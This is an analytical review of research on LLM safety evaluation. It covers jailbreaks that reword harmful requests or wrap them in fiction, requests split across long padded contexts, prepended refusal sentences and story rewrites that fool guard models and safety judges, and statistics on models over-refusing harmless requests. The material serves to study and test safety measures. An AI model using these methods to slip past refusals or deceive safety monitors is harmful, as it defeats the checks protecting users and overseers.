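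When Golchin and Wetter kept one request from each group of near-copies, AdvBench shrank from 520 requests to 207. The near-copies make a perfect score weaker evidence of safety. Kaur calculates that if a model gives no harmful responses to 520 independent prompts, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 0.57%. With 207 prompts, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

Golchin and Wetter also say that even unskilled attackers rarely use such open language. This is plausible, but they offer no data on real attackers. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 ordinary chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But real attacks presumably differ from ordinary queries too, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*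 (2025) argues that people often split a difficult harmful task into questions that each look harmless, so the standard requests may be unrealistic in this way too.

Openly harmful wording is useful for testing jailbreaks, however, because the tester needs a goal that the model should clearly refuse, which the jailbreak then disguises. The criticism is strongest when testers submit the requests unaltered and report the refusal rate as a measure of safety.

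### The same goals in other words

Golchin and Wetter had GPT-5.1 rewrite the requests without the alarming words while keeping their harmful goals. They tested ten models on both versions and also on requests from StrongREJECT, which they had not used to design the method. The table shows average attack success rates (ASRs).

| Requests | Original wording | After one rewrite | After repeated rewrites |
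|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% | 96.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% | 91.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% | 98.0% |

All ten models complied with at least 70.5% of requests after one rewrite. GPT-4o complied with none of AdvBench's original requests and 81% of the rewritten ones. The ten models included Gemini 3 Pro but none of the newer flagship models that FAR.AI tested, so the results don't show how those would respond.

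The middle column best shows the effect of rewriting. For the last column, GPT-5.1 received its failed versions and tried again up to four times, so those results reflect an adaptive attack. Each new attempt also gave the judge another chance to count a failure as a success.

### Whether the requests stayed harmful

These results are evidence of a weakness in the models only if the rewritten requests kept the original harmful goal. GPT-5.1 also served as the judge. It compared each response with the original goal and gave separate ratings for how harmful the response was and how usable its details would be in the real world. An attack succeeded only if the response was both harmful and usable, so a rewrite that lost the original goal should have counted as a failure.

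Three human experts rated 100 of the responses. The judge agreed with the majority on 90% of the safety ratings and 94% of the usability ratings, while pairs of experts agreed on 82% and 77%. But nobody checked whether the rewritten requests had kept their meaning, and high agreement was easy to reach because the judge rated about 88% of the responses in the AdvBench test unsafe.

The judge also had broad instructions to count details that someone could adapt for misuse, "even if abstract, fictional, or hypothetical". It had a different prompt for the original requests, so the figures before and after rewriting don't measure quite the same thing. The judge also rated at least 98% of the unsafe responses usable on average, which is surprising because Souly and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks tend to make answers worse.

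Even a poor judge's errors could not explain most of the increase, though. If the judge caught every real success but also counted half of the failures as successes, the correction formula for ASRs would put the true rate after one rewrite at about 75% on AdvBench and 58% on HarmBench, still far above the rates for the original wording.

The cause of the increase is less clear, because the rewriting both removed alarming words and moved the requests into fictional settings, and Golchin and Wetter never tested the two changes separately. Fictional framing alone is a well-known jailbreak. The experiment shows only that the two changes together defeat most refusals, so it does not fully support their conclusion that refusals depend largely on alarming words.

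Some of the original requests may also have been harmful only because of a single word. *GuidedBench* (2025), an earlier set of harmful requests, stopped using words such as "illegally" to make ordinary questions harmful. Deleting such a word removes most of the harm, so a rewriter has to convey the harmful intent another way. If the rewriter hides the intent so well that a careful reader can't tell a criminal's request from a novelist's, whether the model should refuse depends on what the answer would contain. Working instructions for a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, but refusing to give a general account of how rumours spread would be a false refusal.

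### Filters that recognise the dataset

Prompt filters can learn a different shortcut from safety data. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, jailbreaks and planted instructions, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Most of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones. A classifier that recognised such a dataset from its formatting or style could therefore label its prompts correctly without detecting an attack.

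Fomin measured performance by the chance that a classifier gives a random malicious prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. A classifier that read the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B scored 99.6% when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. When Fomin tested it on each dataset after training it only on the others, it scored 91.2%. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8 to 16.5 points.

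Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop, since a missing dataset can contain a type of attack that the others lack. But Fomin found direct signs of shortcuts. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and 28–44% of the features that mattered most for detecting attacks depended on particular datasets being in the training data. Training data for guard models have a similar gap. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that they include almost no harmful responses containing a refusal phrase.

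### How harmless details become tied to refusal

A shortcut learned from harmful requests can also cause false refusals. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the example of a request for help making a fake testimonial video, in which actors would pose as real customers endorsing a product. Only the deception makes the request harmful, since making a video, endorsing a product and asking "Can you help me" are all harmless.

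Safety training pairs the whole request with a refusal without marking which part made the request harmful. The model may therefore learn to associate refusal with the harmless parts as well, and later refuse someone who wants help with an honest video. Xue and colleagues call these harmless parts refusal triggers.

Developers try to prevent this by including harmless requests with helpful answers in the training data. The training then minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

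*total error = α × error in refusing harmful requests + (1 − α) × error in answering harmless ones*

When α is 1, the harmless examples have no influence. A lower α gives them more weight.

To test the explanation, Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally and securely. They accepted a sanitised request only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then wrote three further versions, each less like the training request than the one before. The final version of the filing-cabinet request was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

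The table shows how often two small models refused these requests before and after training with α = 0.2. The Llama 3 model was a version modified to stop it from refusing.

| Request | Llama 3 8B, before | Llama 3 8B, after | Llama 2 7B, before | Llama 2 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitised | 3.6% | 71.4% | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| Same details, reworded | 3.2% | 70.6% | 16.6% | 66.1% |
| Up to one detail dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 14.9% | 62.3% |
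| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.2% | 31.7% |

With α at 1, the models refused 100% and 95% of the sanitised requests. These rates are weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals may learn to refuse everything. The Llama 3 model still refused 96% of the loosest versions.

The decline down the table is better evidence, especially for Llama 3. Before training, Llama 2 already refused the loosest versions 19 points less often, which could account for about half of its 35-point decline afterward. For Llama 3, the difference was under two points before training and 26 afterward.

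Rewording alone made almost no difference to either model's refusals after training. Refusals fell mainly when the requests lost details, so they seem to depend more on the objects and actions in a request than on its exact phrasing. But the reworded versions kept many of the same nouns, so this test can't fully separate the two effects.

### Repairing false refusals with matched examples

If harmless details cause the false refusals, harmless examples that share these details should be the most useful. Xue and colleagues therefore trained models on 248 sanitised requests with helpful answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions. Both versions also learned from the same harmful requests.

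The table averages their results over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones. Llama 2 and two other models learned by imitating example responses. In Llama 2's examples, the refusals began with a few words of agreement. The last row shows the Llama 3 model after reinforcement learning.

| Model | False refusals: before / generic / matched | ASR: before / generic / matched |
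|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% / 89.6% / 28.5% | 83.4% / 0.5% / 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.9% / 67.5% / 28.5% | 85.5% / 0.3% / 3.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.8% / 57.3% / 22.2% | 48.7% / 7.2% / 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 6.5% / 34.9% / 16.2% | 83.4% / 2.8% / 13.3% |

The matched examples cut false refusals by more than half in every row, with about a ninetieth as much harmless data. But attacks succeeded more often than with the generic examples, by three to five points in the first three rows and by more than ten in the last.

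Xue and colleagues write that their method brought false refusals below the level before training, but their results mostly contradict this. The average false refusal rate is higher than before training in every row, and the rate is lower in only two of the 20 individual comparisons.

The generic examples were also a weak baseline. After training with them, the first Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems. These problems have little in common with harmful requests, so the model was refusing almost everything. A better balance of generic examples might have prevented this. The reinforcement-learning results are a fairer test, because the model trained with generic examples answered every maths problem. It still refused 98% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in OR-Bench's harder set. With matched examples, the refusal rate fell to 57%.

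That rate is still high, and with matched examples all four models refused more than half of this set. The repair therefore leaves the models refusing many of the harmless requests that most resemble harmful ones.

Close matching seems to matter a lot. When Xue and colleagues trained the first Llama 3 model on the versions with up to one detail dropped, its false refusals on a set of ordinary chatbot questions rose from 21.1% to 54.6%, nearly the 57.2% it reached with the generic examples. Its attack success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 8.0% to 3.5%.

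All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models trained on more varied data may behave differently. Xue and colleagues also scored every response by searching for refusal phrases, which can mislabel useless responses and helpful answers that begin with an apology. Such errors could explain some of the smaller rises in ASR, but probably not the 35- to 61-point drops in false refusals when the models learned by imitation.

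### One bias and two kinds of error

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) avoids the main weakness of *Intent Laundering* by changing one word at a time without adding a fictional setting. The study tested eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, replacing the word in each request that seemed to contribute most to refusal with a synonym that had no harmful association.

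Replacing alarming words lowered refusals of harmless requests by 5 to 29 points, while replacing a neutral word lowered them by 1 to 5 points. Replacing alarming words also lowered refusals of harmful requests, by 8 to 23 points. A model that relies on alarming words can therefore refuse a harmless request because of its wording and answer a harmful one that sounds innocent.

These effects are much smaller than those of *Intent Laundering*, but the edits are much smaller too. A guard model's harmfulness scores for the responses rose by at most 0.04, so most of the lost refusals did not lead to harmful answers. For about a quarter of the harmful requests, the researchers could not find a harmless-sounding synonym that kept the meaning. In those requests, the alarming word was the clearest statement of what the user wanted, and a model would be right to react to it.

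Words that have nothing to do with a request can also trigger refusals. When Zhang and colleagues inserted a single unrelated harmful word into requests that Qwen3.5-4B often answered, its refusal rate rose by 19 to 33 points, depending on the word's position. They counted only cases in which the model, asked in a separate chat, could reliably pick out the word that didn't belong. Language models, not people, checked that the synonyms preserved meaning, and the researchers did not test whether safety training had created this sensitivity.

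Refusals depend on a request's content as well as its wording. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) compared harmful and harmless requests in both alarming and plain wording and found that harmful content multiplied the odds of refusal by about 167 and alarming wording by about nine.

To separate the effect of a request's wording from the effect of its harmfulness, a test needs harmful and harmless requests in both alarming and plain words. XSTest supplies harmless requests with alarming words, but testers also need harmful requests in plain words to expose attacks that a word filter misses. Similarly, Xue and colleagues' matched training examples show a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but the model would also need harmful requests in ordinary language, paired with refusals.

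## Safety judges swayed by apologies and by order

The judges that score safety tests can also rely on word cues, which then affect the scores. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) in effect ran invariance tests on 11 language models acting as judges, changing features of a response unrelated to its safety.

Their data came from 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxic language, sexual content and child sexual abuse. Five chat models had answered the prompts, and trained annotators had marked the safer response in each of 2,303 pairs. The researchers tested five features:

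- an apology at the start of the response;
- a fake citation;
- a closing offer of further help;
- longer wording with the same meaning;
- the order in which the judge sees the two responses.

### The tie test and the win-rate test

In the tie test, a judge compares a response with a copy that has one added feature, such as an apology. Both have the same harmful or harmless content, so the right answer is a tie. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the judge picks the altered copy minus the percentage in which it picks the original. A judge that picks the apologetic copy 60% of the time, the original 10% and a tie 30% scores +50.

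The win-rate test is closer to ordinary use. A judge compares responses from two different models, and the researchers record how often it calls each model's response safer. They then add an apology to all of one model's responses and have the judge compare the responses again. The change in that model's win rate measures the apology's effect. They repeat this with the other model and average the two changes.

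The table shows the results for seven of the judges. A positive order score means the judge favoured the first response, and a negative one means it favoured the second.

| Judge | Apology, tie test | Apology, win-rate test | Order, tie test | Order, win-rate test | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | +5 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 0 | −15 | 68% |
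| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −11 | −29 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +9 | +18 | 71% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −1 | −16 | 70% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | −36 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | +13 | 62% |

With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a 15-point shift would raise a win rate of 45% to 60%, so a model could overtake a safer rival by apologising before doing what the user asked. Random variation can't explain a shift of that size. When the researchers repeated the same comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its votes, but its win rates moved by only half a point.

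Apologies had less effect in the win-rate test, probably because two models' responses usually differ in ways that matter more. Order often had more effect there. GPT-4o recognised identical texts as ties but favoured the second of two different responses by 15 points, so testing with only identical copies would have missed the bias. Showing the judge every pair in both orders stops order from favouring either model, but doubles the number of judgements. It does not remove the effect of apologies, because they stay in the response in either order.

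The other features mattered less in the win-rate test. Longer wording and offers of help shifted win rates by two points at most, while fake citations lowered them by up to eight.

### Why agreement with people was not enough

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. In this study, Llama 3 70B's verdicts matched the annotators' labels most often but were strongly biased towards apologies. Command R Plus had one of the two lowest agreement rates, but apologies hardly affected its verdicts.

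A judge can agree with people for the wrong reason if the labelled data are biased. Suppose that in 80 of 100 pairs only the safer response apologises, and in the other 20 neither response does. A judge that always picks the apology, and guesses when there isn't one, will agree with the human labels on about 90 pairs. Its agreement will fall sharply on a model that apologises and then complies.

Robustness alone isn't enough, because a judge that called every pair a tie would pass the tests for both apology and order effects. Command R Plus may have benefited from a readiness to call ties, but its 13-point preference for the first response shows that it didn't always call them.

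The agreement rates may also be somewhat low because judges and annotators had different instructions. Judges were told to call a tie when two responses were equally safe, while annotators were encouraged to pick the better-written one unless the two were very similar.

### What juries repaired

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into juries that decide by majority vote. This works well if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each misjudge about 20% of responses and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong on about 10% (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³). If all three misjudge the same responses, the jury will still be wrong on about 20%.

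One jury contained all the larger models, and another contained all the smaller ones. The third had only Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which the researchers chose for their robustness, agreement with people and opposite biases. For example, Llama 3 70B favoured the first response, while Claude 3 Sonnet favoured the second. This jury was the least sensitive to irrelevant features, and its 70% agreement with people was close to the best single judge's 71%.

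The jury remained sensitive to apologies and to the order of the responses. In their individual scores, two of the three jurors favoured apologies and two favoured the first response, which may explain why the majority leaned the same way. The researchers chose the jurors using results from the same data they then tested the jury on, so the improvement might be smaller on a new dataset.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* provides further evidence that judges share mistakes. It measured the accuracy of each judge in a group of four on the responses that the other three had all misclassified. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these responses. If the judges' errors had been independent, their accuracy would have changed little.

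### Newer judges

The judges in *Safer or Luckier?* are now old. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer or more specialised set-ups, including a simple list of refusal phrases. These judges labelled one response at a time as safe or unsafe, rather than comparing pairs. The researchers added fixed text before or after 600 responses, half of them harmful and half refusals, without changing the responses themselves.

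The table shows how often two kinds of added text changed a correct "unsafe" verdict to "safe", and how often each judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the same input.

| Judge | Inconsistent on repeats | Added refusal | Added claim of a legitimate purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, general instructions | 0.5% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, instructions to grade only content | 0.5% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
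| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 8.3% | 12.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 4.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of these judges were barely affected. The two that were affected had different weaknesses, and asking them again didn't help much. Taking the majority of three verdicts lowered GPT-4o mini's rate only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and Llama Guard 4 made the same mistake all three times on 11.9% of the responses with a claimed purpose.

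The two rows for GPT-4o mini use the same model, so the difference between them comes from the instructions. The general instructions already warned that a refusal followed by harmful detail is unsafe. A shorter prompt to ignore tone and look only for usable harmful content worked far better. Zhou and colleagues tried this on one small model and tested no frontier models as judges. The added refusal also came with a second misleading phrase, so the 19.9% may not be due to the refusal alone.

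Such errors can make two equally safe models look different, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example. Here, that could happen if only one of the models tends to open its harmful answers with a refusal.

Order effects vary just as widely among newer models. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how 21 general-purpose judges compared the quality of chatbot answers, rather than their safety. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within 0.4 percentage points of half, Gemini 3.1 Pro within 3.8 and GPT-5.4 within 8.3. Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2, although both gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated a comparison. Consistent verdicts on repeated tests therefore don't rule out bias. A judge that picks the first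 answer about half the time may still be sensitive to order, because verdicts that shift towards the first answer cancel out those that shift towards the second.

Some newer judges also agree closely with people on safety. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a human annotator labelled 185 responses for harmful compliance and agreed with a kappa of 0.86. The older judges agreed with people much less on which of two responses was safer, though that may be a harder task.

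A tester can't assume that a judge will apply the standard set out in its prompt. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, to classify requests as safe or unsafe. Irrelevant background information hardly affected the judges' accuracy, and explanations of unfamiliar slang improved it. But when the researchers changed the definition of safety in the instructions, the judges mostly kept giving verdicts that fitted the usual definition.

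### Refusal phrases in the training data of guard models

*When Refusal Looks Safe* attributes the effect of added refusals on guard models to a bias in their training data. Developers often collect the harmless responses from safety-trained chatbots, which tend to refuse harmful requests, and the harmful responses from models without safety training. WildGuardMix contains 10,651 refusals of harmful requests, all labeled "harmless". In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled "harmful". A guard model can therefore learn that a refusal phrase means a harmless response, because that rule is almost never wrong in training.

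To test for this shortcut, the researchers added each of three refusal sentences to the start of 282 harmful responses. As a control, they did the same with three sentences that contained no refusal. The table shows the share of harmful responses for which at least one of the three sentences changed a correct verdict to "harmless".

| Guard model | Training data | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
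|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Not public | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Not public | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Not public | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Not public | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard 8B | Aegis2 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
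| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Based on Aegis2 | 4.9% | 3.6% |

WildGuard caught 67% of the harmful responses in their original form. Adding one of the refusal sentences cut that to about 30%.

The last two models reacted hardly more to refusals than to the control sentences. Their training data, Aegis2, include 5,200 additional safe responses, many of which explain a danger or suggest an alternative instead of simply refusing. This makes refusal phrases less closely associated with safe responses in the data. The pattern supports the researchers' explanation but doesn't prove it, because the guard models also differ in size, design and training method. A direct test would train the same model twice, with and without harmful responses that contain refusals.

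Misclassifying the altered responses as refusals doesn't fully explain the guard models' changed safety verdicts. WildGuard also labels each response as a refusal or compliance, and in 38% of the cases where its safety verdict changed, it still labelled the response as compliance. For Qwen3Guard 8B, the figure was 81%.

The researchers repaired seven of the models without retraining them. In each model, they switched off the attention heads and neurons that contributed to the changed verdicts, which made up between 0.7% and 8.6% of the total. The average failure rate fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, with almost no loss in ordinary accuracy, though GuardReasoner 1B still failed on 11.7% of the harmful responses. The repair also worked on two other datasets and when the refusal sentences appeared in the middle or at the end of a response. But the researchers used the same three sentences to find the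 components and to test the repair, so it may work less well against other wording.

### The same content in another style

A response's style can also change without adding an apology or a refusal. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, news reports and stories. When people labeled the rewrites, their labels matched the original ones at least 99% of the time.

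Rewriting responses as stories made the HarmBench classifier miss 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. The share missed rose from 50% to 70% for ShieldGemma, another guard model, and from 2% to 12% for WildGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed slightly fewer than before but wrongly flagged more harmless responses. Bullet points made little difference to any of the four judges.

These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 50 harmful responses. WildGuard's rise amounts to five responses, and even if all five changes went in the same direction, a result that lopsided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The HarmBench classifier's rise amounts to 12 responses and is harder to attribute to chance. Rewriting is also a less clean test than adding a sentence, because a story may blur some of the harmful detail without changing a yes-or-no label.

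Eiras and colleagues then added harmless text designed to mislead the judges. With one version, WildGuard missed all 50 harmful responses. The HarmBench classifier, which had handled stories worst, was the only one of the four judges that missed no more than before. A tester therefore can't predict how a judge will cope with one kind of change from how it coped with another.

### The best of many samples

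The errors described so far mostly make harmful responses look safe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* is mainly about the opposite error, which makes attacks look more successful than they are. This error matters most for best-of-N attacks, which generate many responses to slightly altered versions of a request and keep the one that a judge rates most harmful.

A judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful, depends on how often the attack works. The table compares two attacks scored by the same hypothetical judge, which catches 90% of harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

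| | Attack that often works | Attack that rarely works |
|---|---|---|
| Responses generated | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful responses | 300 | 10 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 270 | 9 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 7 | 100 |
| Precision | 97% | 8% |

Keeping only the highest-rated response doesn't solve the problem, because the judge's worst mistakes may get its highest ratings.

The researchers correct for this by multiplying the reported attack success rate (ASR) by the judge's precision:

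*corrected ASR = reported ASR × precision*

An attack with a reported ASR of 90% and a precision of 30% has a corrected ASR of 27%. An attack with a reported ASR of 50% and a precision of 80% has a corrected ASR of 40%, so correction reverses the ranking.

To estimate the judge's precision, the researchers collected human labels for 6,642 responses that a StrongREJECT judge had flagged as harmful. The responses came from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. Annotators scored them from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A score of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions in the response would not have worked.

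The paper's summary of these labels mistakenly gives 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, when 1,437 is 22% of 6,642. The percentages are probably swapped, since the paper also reports that labels became less common from 1 to 5. It also calls the split "relatively balanced", which fits neither reading. A reported ASR of 90% would fall to about 20% if precision is 22%, but only to about 70% if it is 78%. Neither figure applies to a particular attack, because the total combines attacks and models in unequal numbers.

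The correction can also be too severe. In the hypothetical example, the attack that rarely works still produced ten harmful responses, which an attacker could find by reading through the flagged ones. Multiplying by 8% would make the model seem to resist the attack almost completely. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each has an independent 22% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response is 71% with five responses and 92% with ten. In practice, the chances may not be independent, because a judge may misread every response to the same request.

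They also propose a benchmark of the 41 of the original 100 requests on which judges were most accurate. This raised average accuracy to 70%, from a baseline that the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another. Some improvement was inevitable, because they selected the requests by the judges' accuracy. A test limited to these requests would also miss harms that are difficult to recognise.

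Labelling only flagged responses is enough to measure the StrongREJECT judge's precision, but it leaves out the harmful responses the judge missed. If a judge flags 40 of 100 responses and 30 of those are harmful, the corrected ASR is 30%, but if the judge missed another ten harmful responses, the true rate is 40%. These labels also aren't enough to estimate the two error rates needed for Chouldechova and colleagues' fuller correction, since both depend on responses the judge did not flag. To estimate them, researchers would also have to label a random sample of the unflagged responses, including some that open with a refusal and then comply.

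## Refusing harmful requests in long and cluttered contexts

Refusal tests usually give a model one short request. Agents work from much longer prompts, full of documents, tool descriptions and earlier results. Irrelevant text in these prompts can make a model's answers less accurate, and Lee and colleagues claim that it also weakens safety. Based on results from NoisyBench, they write that "mere random distractors are sufficient to bypass guardrails and induce misalignment".

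### NoisyBench's alignment scores

Lee and colleagues support this claim with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 94.0 to 60.5, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 93.0 to 33.7. But in the paper's own results, both falls came from near-matches. With random documents, the two models scored 90 and 87.

The table averages the scores of all seven models on BBQ and on two sets of questions about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would act to protect itself.

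| Test | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats | Near-matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 89 | 79 | 82 | 60 |
| Survival instinct | 77 | 63 | 56 | 65 |
| Self-awareness | 89 | 77 | 66 | 75 |

Most of BBQ's ten-point fall with random documents came from two small models. The other five lost between two and eight points.

BBQ also marks answers as right or wrong, so a lower score may reflect distraction rather than a change in values. The right answer to many of its questions is that nobody can tell, and a near-match full of plausible detail could persuade a model to choose a definite answer. A model guessing among three options would be right at least once in NoisyBench's usual eight attempts 96% of the time, so DeepSeek-R1 must have been repeating the same mistakes rather than just guessing. The score doesn't show whether those mistakes matched a stereotype.

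The results on the survival-instinct questions support the claim better. Adding random documents lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 84.7 to 49.5, and adding unrelated chats lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 84.4 to 53.7. Random text can therefore change how a model answers questions about itself, but only a test with harmful requests would show whether it gets past a model's safeguards.

### Refusals with irrelevant text added

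Lee and colleagues ran such a test, and its results mostly contradict their claim. They disguised harmful requests from StrongREJECT and HarmBench with two known jailbreak methods, then added random documents or unrelated chats. The table shows the average refusal rate for the two sets.

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Unrelated chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.5% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
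| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% | 37.7% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 49.0% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.5% | 42.2% | 57.5% |

Only gpt-oss-120b refused less often with both kinds of distractor, and the drops were small. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused more often with both. To check whether the models had become more cautious in general, Lee and colleagues also gave them the harmless requests in XSTest. False refusals stayed about the same or fell, so general caution doesn't explain the increase in refusals.

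The percentages appear to be based on about 100 requests per set. If so, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 11-point rise is barely outside the margin of error, and most of the other changes are within it. Lee and colleagues suggest that distractors make the signs of a jailbreak stand out. The distractors might instead interfere with the jailbreak, much as they interfere with a maths problem. Lee and colleagues left out near-matches, the distractors that did the most damage elsewhere, because models often refused to write them for harmful requests.

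Related documents are a more realistic concern, because many chatbots search for documents and add them to the prompt. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) found that eight of eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieved documents, with large increases in unsafe answers. To find out why, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, gave five open-weight models 346 harmful questions in four conditions: with no documents, random documents, documents on the same topic, and a set of documents that included the answer.

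All five models gave harmful answers most often when the documents included the answer and least often when the documents were random. Documents on the same topic made Qwen2.5-7B, and to a lesser extent Phi-4, less safe than having no documents. The other three models gave harmful answers about as often as they did without documents, or less often. Length alone therefore did not make these models unsafe.

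But a model that fails to answer a harmful question may be unable to answer rather than unwilling. Gemma 3 12B answered 25.7% of the harmful questions accurately without documents, 74.9% when the documents included the answer, and only 2.0% with random documents. Since it could answer more of the questions without any documents, it may have looked for the answer in the random ones and reported that it wasn't there. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue that testers should not count such replies as evidence that a model is unwilling to help.

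### Much longer prompts

*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of harmless padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark that asks agents to carry out harmful tasks with simulated tools. With random tokens as padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%. The paper's summary gives its final rate as 10%, but the main text reports that it only halved. GPT-5's rate stayed high.

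These changes in refusal don't translate directly into more or less danger. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell from 80% to 40%, so some of its new refusals may have come from confusion. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even the harmless tasks. An agent that agrees to a harmful task and then fails at it has a safety problem that may stay hidden until someone improves how it handles long prompts.

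The ability of GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast to carry out tasks declined more slowly when the padding came before the task than when it came after. A test that always puts the request last may therefore miss some of the effects of length.

### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

In all of these tests, the user states the harmful aim somewhere in the prompt. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a model has to infer that aim. They took 100 requests from AdvBench and either left each one whole or split it into pieces, none of which gave the full aim. They scattered the pieces through text from old books and ended with a neutral question. Both versions had the same harmful aim, so a model that refused one should have refused the other.

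The table shows the average share of safe responses from 15 models. The second row combines three ways of dividing the request.

| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim inferred | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Having to infer the aim lowered scores by 45 points even before the researchers added any other text. Adding 64,000 tokens made the problem worse, lowering scores by another 13 points, compared with five when the aim was stated.

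With 64,000 tokens added, GPT-5.2 still gave safe responses to 78% of the divided requests, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for only 6%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of safe responses to requests with stated aims also fell, from 100% to 55%. Two models became clearly safer on the divided requests with the added tokens. Qwen3-Next 80B rose from 44% to 60%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 8% to 22%.

A model might give a safe response only because it failed to put the pieces together. Fu and colleagues therefore divided harmless requests in the same way. With 64,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b worked out the aims of 95–100% of the harmless requests, but gave safe responses to only 48% of the harmful ones. It could evidently put the pieces together, so its unsafe responses came from failing to refuse the harmful aims it had inferred.

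In the same control, gpt-oss-20b found only 75% of the harmless aims that the researchers had stated outright at 64,000 tokens, so some of its apparently safe responses to stated harmful requests may have come from overlooking the request. Fu and colleagues also counted a response as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five scores, so partial help counted as safe.

More reasoning made safe responses more common. In 64,000-token contexts, gpt-oss-120b responded safely to 12% of the divided requests at low reasoning effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b in 16,000-token contexts shows that it put the pieces together without identifying the harm in 73% of cases at low effort and 13% at high effort. In another 10–20% of cases, it gave a warning but still complied.

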